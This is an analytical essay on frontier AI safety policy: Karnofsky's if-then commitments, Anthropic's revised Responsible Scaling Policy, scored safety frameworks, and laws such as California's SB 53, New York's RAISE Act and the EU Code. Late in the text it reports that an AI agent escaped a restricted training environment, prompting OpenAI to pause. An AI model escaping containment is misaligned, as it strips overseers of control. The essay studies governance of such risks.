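For the levels above ASL-3, Karnofsky thinks the targets did harm. People understood them to require protection against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much. The goals were too remote to motivate anyone. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could also have been extremely damaging to the company, so he felt "an enormous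 amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But such pressure matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, and the company acknowledged that same month that one of its AI research thresholds was becoming harder to rule out and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

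Karnofsky concluded that a good target should be ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, so that the company will not later regret working toward it. The old targets came from asking what would make the risk low, a question that may have no achievable answer.

Anthropic now publishes goals of the new kind in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. One was to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027, with only "moderate confidence" of success, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met the goal on 6 October 2026. This is encouraging, although a company that chooses its own goals and judges its own progress will tend to choose goals it can reach.

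### Developers will wait if they are not ready

Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that, in the long run, voluntary commitments should not be expected to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He also saw that careless developers would gain an advantage if they continued while careful ones waited.

Karnofsky suggested that early commitments include an escape clause, which would let a developer abandon its commitment if someone without similar precautions was close to building a more capable model. METR had proposed that a developer using such a clause first exhaust other ways of reducing the danger, and then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

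*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, explains how Anthropic widened its own escape clause. In 2023 the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Painter said in February 2025 that companies still needed to settle what would count as pressing for government action and how much they would have to tell the public.

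A year later, Anthropic largely gave up the commitment to which the clause was an exception. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky led the development of Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped this language. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from what it recommends for the whole industry, such as security against state-backed thieves. It also introduced the Roadmap, along with Risk Reports every three to six months on the dangers of Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally.

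Anthropic kept this structure in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. A delay clause survives in an appendix, but only for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and only in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
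- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but its default has changed. Williams and Freund write that the company used to start from a high level of protection that it could lower if others did not match it, and now starts from a lower level that it will raise if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

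Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Karnofsky agrees that a lone pause would probably do little good, but for a somewhat different reason. He thinks many AI companies do not believe in the risks or do not care, and would welcome a rival's withdrawal as a better chance to win. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, he rejected the idea that AI companies all wish they could slow down and race only because the others do. If he is right, an offer to delay when competitors are equally careful may seldom take effect.

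Karnofsky also thinks a company pausing in the grey zone would look alarmist, because it could not yet convince others of the danger. Invoking the escape clause would have the same problem, and might only show other developers that they could drop their commitments without anyone minding. He can imagine circumstances when a unilateral pause would be right, but does not trust himself to define them in advance. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, which were meant to motivate safety work, try out rules that governments might adopt, and build agreement about the risks.

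Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but later accepted most of it. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A pause would also have been a credible sign of danger. They do not expect the same of a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead. Painter raised a related worry about "frog-boiling", in which danger rises slowly without any single moment setting off an alarm.

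Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He agrees that admitting the change was better than hiding it, but argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and that what remains are "only statements of intent". He quotes an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who had told a sceptic that the conditions under which the company committed to pausing were "very clear". Another employee, Drake Thomas, conceded that he and others had made the early commitments sound more ironclad than they were. Mowshowitz argues that commitments had force because people would be angry if they were broken, so Karnofsky cannot treat that anger as another reason to have fewer of them.

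Karnofsky had allowed for some of this in 2024. He described the commitments as experiments, proposed the escape clause, and said that keeping risk low would eventually require regulation and probably international coordination. But he also made delay part of the definition of an if-then commitment, and treated the escape clause as an exception for a situation that was "hopefully not imminent". In 2026 he wrote that unilateral commitments to pause had never been a good idea. Most of what Anthropic now promises to do regardless of its competitors no longer meets his 2024 definition, because the company can miss its targets and carry on.

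One benefit Karnofsky expected was greater honesty, because a company can more easily admit crossing a threshold if it does not then have to stop. There has been one partial test. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the US securities regulator on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, and had said the day before that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold. Karnofsky had said that such a declaration would be very damaging under the old policy. But this one came in a share prospectus, where a company has legal reasons to be frank, and it may have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days earlier, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from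 its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Williams and Freund had argued that if the real problem was collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. By November its chief executive was doing so more openly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation alongside voluntary steps by the company.

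## The proposed path from voluntary commitments to regulation

Karnofsky did not expect company promises to be enough, partly because developers compete for large commercial prizes. His Carnegie Endowment paper also gives a reason that would apply even if today's leading developers all kept their word. Any given AI capability gets cheaper and easier to produce over time, so more developers will reach each tripwire, and it becomes less likely that all of them will follow the same precautions. Karnofsky concluded that governments should eventually regulate developers more strictly than the developers would regulate themselves.

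He also thought that 2024 was probably too early for governments to prescribe specific commitments, since a law might have locked in immature tests. He wanted companies to find out what worked, so that lawmakers could then require it. He gave an example timetable, which runs roughly as follows when counted from September 2024:

- Until late 2025 or late 2026, more institutions publish voluntary commitments, and those that already have them learn which tests and precautions are practical.
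- From late 2025 or late 2026, attention shifts to formal industry standards and to outside audits of whether companies keep their commitments.
- From late 2026 at the earliest, governments can write regulations based on commitments that have proved practical.

Companies would adopt commitments and keep revising them. AI safety institutes and civil society groups would publish their own non-binding recommendations, more ambitious than anything companies had volunteered, as a check on the companies' choices. Experts in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity would propose tripwires and tests. Policymakers would ask companies about their tripwires in hearings and letters, and could give companies incentives to write commitments without dictating what they contain.

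### Frameworks, audits and standards

Judged by the number of published frameworks, the first step went roughly as Karnofsky hoped. He could point to three detailed company frameworks in 2024, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues found twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Six other companies that had signed the Seoul pledge, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the pledge nor published a framework. Karnofsky had expected this problem as more developers caught up.

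The quality of the frameworks was much less impressive. Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each one on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The criteria are demanding for a young field, but a company that matched its best-scoring peer on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so immature science explains only part of the weakness.

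The scores reflect what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. The criteria also reward a company for having a threshold even if the threshold is badly chosen. (SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.)

The frameworks scored poorly on the parts an if-then commitment depends on. No company scored above 10 percent for setting measurable standards for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. On the promise to halt development if safeguards fall short, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50 percent each, and the other eight scored 25 percent or less. Anthropic's score was for its May 2025 policy, and it has since dropped its general commitment to pause.

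Stelling and colleagues also report that a draft of xAI's framework set specific capability thresholds as tripwires. Grok 4, which the company released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out.

Outside audits have developed more slowly. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described any substantial outside check on whether their security met the required level, and both scored 25 percent for it. Anthropic has since started working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees. But there is still no established profession for this work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a proposed testing regime in June, noted that the plan relied on private assessors who would have to start from scratch. It suggested that government assessors might be faster, since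 there were only about five frontier developers.

Formal standards seem to have advanced least. The International Organization for Standardization published a general standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, before Karnofsky's paper, but that standard sets no tripwires.

### What the laws require

Lawmakers acted before audits and standards had matured. The European Union published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, California enacted SB 53 in September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. All three build on the companies' own frameworks, but they differ on whether a developer ever has to hold back a model.

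| Law or code | Who chooses the tripwires and mitigations | When a developer must hold back a model |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Only if its own framework requires it |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The developer | Only if its own framework requires it |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, within criteria set by the Code | If it finds the risk unacceptable |

SB 53 places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, apply mitigations and use outside assessors. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law makes voluntary commitments enforceable but doesn't require them to be any stronger. A developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes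 the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues add that it is unclear what would legally count as a violation, and it is hard to show that a company has broken its word if it said only that it "may consider" a pause.

A company can also keep its legal promises separate from its broader ones. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before the California law took effect. Stelling and colleagues judged it less comprehensive than the company's existing Responsible Scaling Policy. If the law covers only the compliance document, Anthropic can change the rest of its policy without legal consequence.

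New York came closer to requiring developers to hold back dangerous models. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments, which removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The New York law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

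The EU Code is the nearest of the three to a binding if-then commitment. Companies choose whether to sign it, but the underlying duties come from the EU's AI Act, and a company that does not sign must show that it complies in some other way. Signatories define risk tiers by what a model can do, allow a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. The Code therefore has a tripwire, mitigations and a delay clause. But the developer sets the tiers and is the first to judge whether a model has reached them, so a great deal depends on how firmly the EU's AI Office is willing to challenge those decisions.

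SB 53 and the RAISE Act look more like the interim step in Karnofsky's plan than the final one. He suggested that governments encourage companies to write their own commitments before prescribing any, and these laws do that with penalties. They also mostly don't address his worry about capabilities getting cheaper, because a small company that builds a dangerous model falls below California's revenue threshold.

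Karnofsky thinks it is easier to pass a law that requires what companies already do. The record in California and New York supports this. In September 2024, the month his paper came out, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A year later he signed a law requiring frameworks like those the leading companies had already published. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, also accepted a requirement for frameworks and rejected a similar prohibition.

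Critics can object that this route invites regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting start-ups. SB 53's revenue threshold answers the concern about start-ups fairly well, since the law's main burdens fall on the largest companies. It is harder to answer the complaint that rules modelled on company practice will be too lenient. A law based on the typical framework would be copying one that scored 18 percent, and lawmakers have less to copy when a company weakens its policy. Karnofsky's safeguard was that safety institutes and civil society would publish stricter proposals for lawmakers to use, but the laws so far have drawn mainly on what the companies wrote.

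### Did conditional rules crowd out direct ones?

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, thinks the whole plan was a mistake. Responding to Karnofsky's February 2026 account, he recalled that people worried about AI had faced a choice about three years earlier. Some, including Habryka, wanted to tell policymakers that AI was already moving too fast and should slow down. Others wanted to ask only for conditional commitments, which people who doubted the danger could also accept. By his estimate, about 60 percent of the field's talent and funding went to the conditional plan. Under that plan, organisations such as METR would develop tests for the "ifs", and people inside companies and governments would work out the "thens".

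Habryka says this approach failed. By his account, no company or country really signed up, the few companies that came close regretted it, and nobody worked out how to build a capability test into a law. "There are no ifs, there are also no thens," he wrote. He would rather have pressed for measures that take effect immediately, such as making developers liable for harm, halting data centre construction or taxing chips. He also wanted more people to argue directly to policymakers that AI poses an extinction risk. In his experience, policymakers who take the subject seriously usually conclude that they must prevent superintelligence.

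Karnofsky agrees that some of the founding hopes for responsible scaling policies now look untenable, because there was much less political will to slow AI down than he had hoped. But he thinks this is an even stronger argument against campaigns for an immediate pause, since he had seen roughly no support for limiting the size of training runs. He argues that the idea of testing for dangerous capabilities and adding suitable mitigations has changed how companies behave, and that SB 53 and the EU Code both contain significant elements of it. He also thinks a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point his original framework implied, because it would have kept researchers from learning from more advanced models while hardly reducing the risk of catastrophe.

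Habryka replied that he had not been arguing for a sudden pause in 2023, and Karnofsky objected that "direct regulation" was too broad a category to compare fairly with one specific policy. They also disagreed about how many people had worked on the conditional plan. Habryka first said that most of Anthropic's safety work had revolved around its Responsible Scaling Policy, then lowered his estimate to 15–20 percent. One of METR's leaders denied that it had drawn many experienced technical researchers away from other safety work.

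The laws support part of each view. The EU Code asks developers to set capability tiers and to stop if they find the risk unacceptable, so Habryka is wrong that the conditional approach got nowhere. But he is right that none of these laws does what Karnofsky's worked example did, which was to name a particular capability and the precautions it requires. Direct measures have done no better so far, though nobody can say how they would have done if most of the field had supported them. SB 1047 was vetoed, and a halt to data centre construction is still only a proposal.

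### Proposals to slow or limit AI in 2026

Karnofsky's claim that hardly anyone supported slowing AI down soon became less true. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which by September had 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Their request addresses an assumption of Karnofsky's framework, that somebody will be able to enforce a delay when one is needed. It is not an if-then commitment, however, because it includes neither a tripwire nor a precaution.

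The White House took a gentler approach. On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering making it binding. The accord could help the second step of Karnofsky's timetable by increasing demand for auditors, but its commitments are not conditional on any AI capability.

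The day before, OpenAI had suggested a stricter rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. This requirement would apply regardless of test results. It is closer to the burden of proof that Bengio and colleagues wanted than to Karnofsky's formula.

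Anthropic has asked for binding rules that go further than the state laws. Amodei said in June that safety advocates had settled for transparency laws while AI's more radical effects were still hard to see, and that these laws were not enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Under the company's proposal, developers would also hire independent evaluators, and the government could block risky models.

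That power to block comes close to Karnofsky's end goal, because an outside authority would control the delay clause. The testing regime that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed the same month shows how easily a bill could lose that power. Under that regime, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, would have tested every frontier model before release, but it could not have blocked a release, and a developer could have released its model if the tests ran past a deadline.

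On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The first three would apply to frontier developers in general, whether or not a tripwire had been reached. As a small step toward the speed limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). That wait has a trigger, but it ends after a fixed time whether or not precautions are ready.

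Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. OpenAI says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a restricted training environment. Both companies accepted delays for the sake of safety, which is more than Karnofsky or his critics might have predicted. But neither company has tied its delay to a published tripwire, so outsiders had no rule to hold them to when they decided to stop and resume.

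Congress has passed nothing comparable. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, though Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027 and may try to pass a bill over White House resistance. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's ideas have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. A federal law could also set back the conditional approach if it replaced state laws with weaker rules. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees.

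OpenAI made the clearest if-then proposal of the year, also on 30 November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. A company could pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Pachocki had proposed this a few days earlier, with the condition that companies not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. This has all the parts of Karnofsky's formula, including the delay.

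The main difference is the tripwire. Karnofsky wanted to test for particular dangers, while perplexity measures a model's general strength, more like a compute threshold. A company can measure perplexity far more quickly than it can run a laboratory trial with novices, and the result is harder to dispute. But a perplexity score does not show whether a model can help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid, so it gives little guidance on which precautions to prepare.

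Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but found three drawbacks in this one. He explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the score describes a model after its first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. It therefore misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies could also game it easily, and a limit based on it would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

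Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress such a limit would miss. Among reasoning models with published weights, general capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52 percent as fast as it did among the best such models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov calls far from certain, even freezing perplexity would only about halve the speed of progress.

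Altman and Brockman would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where to set it, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to companies that didn't.
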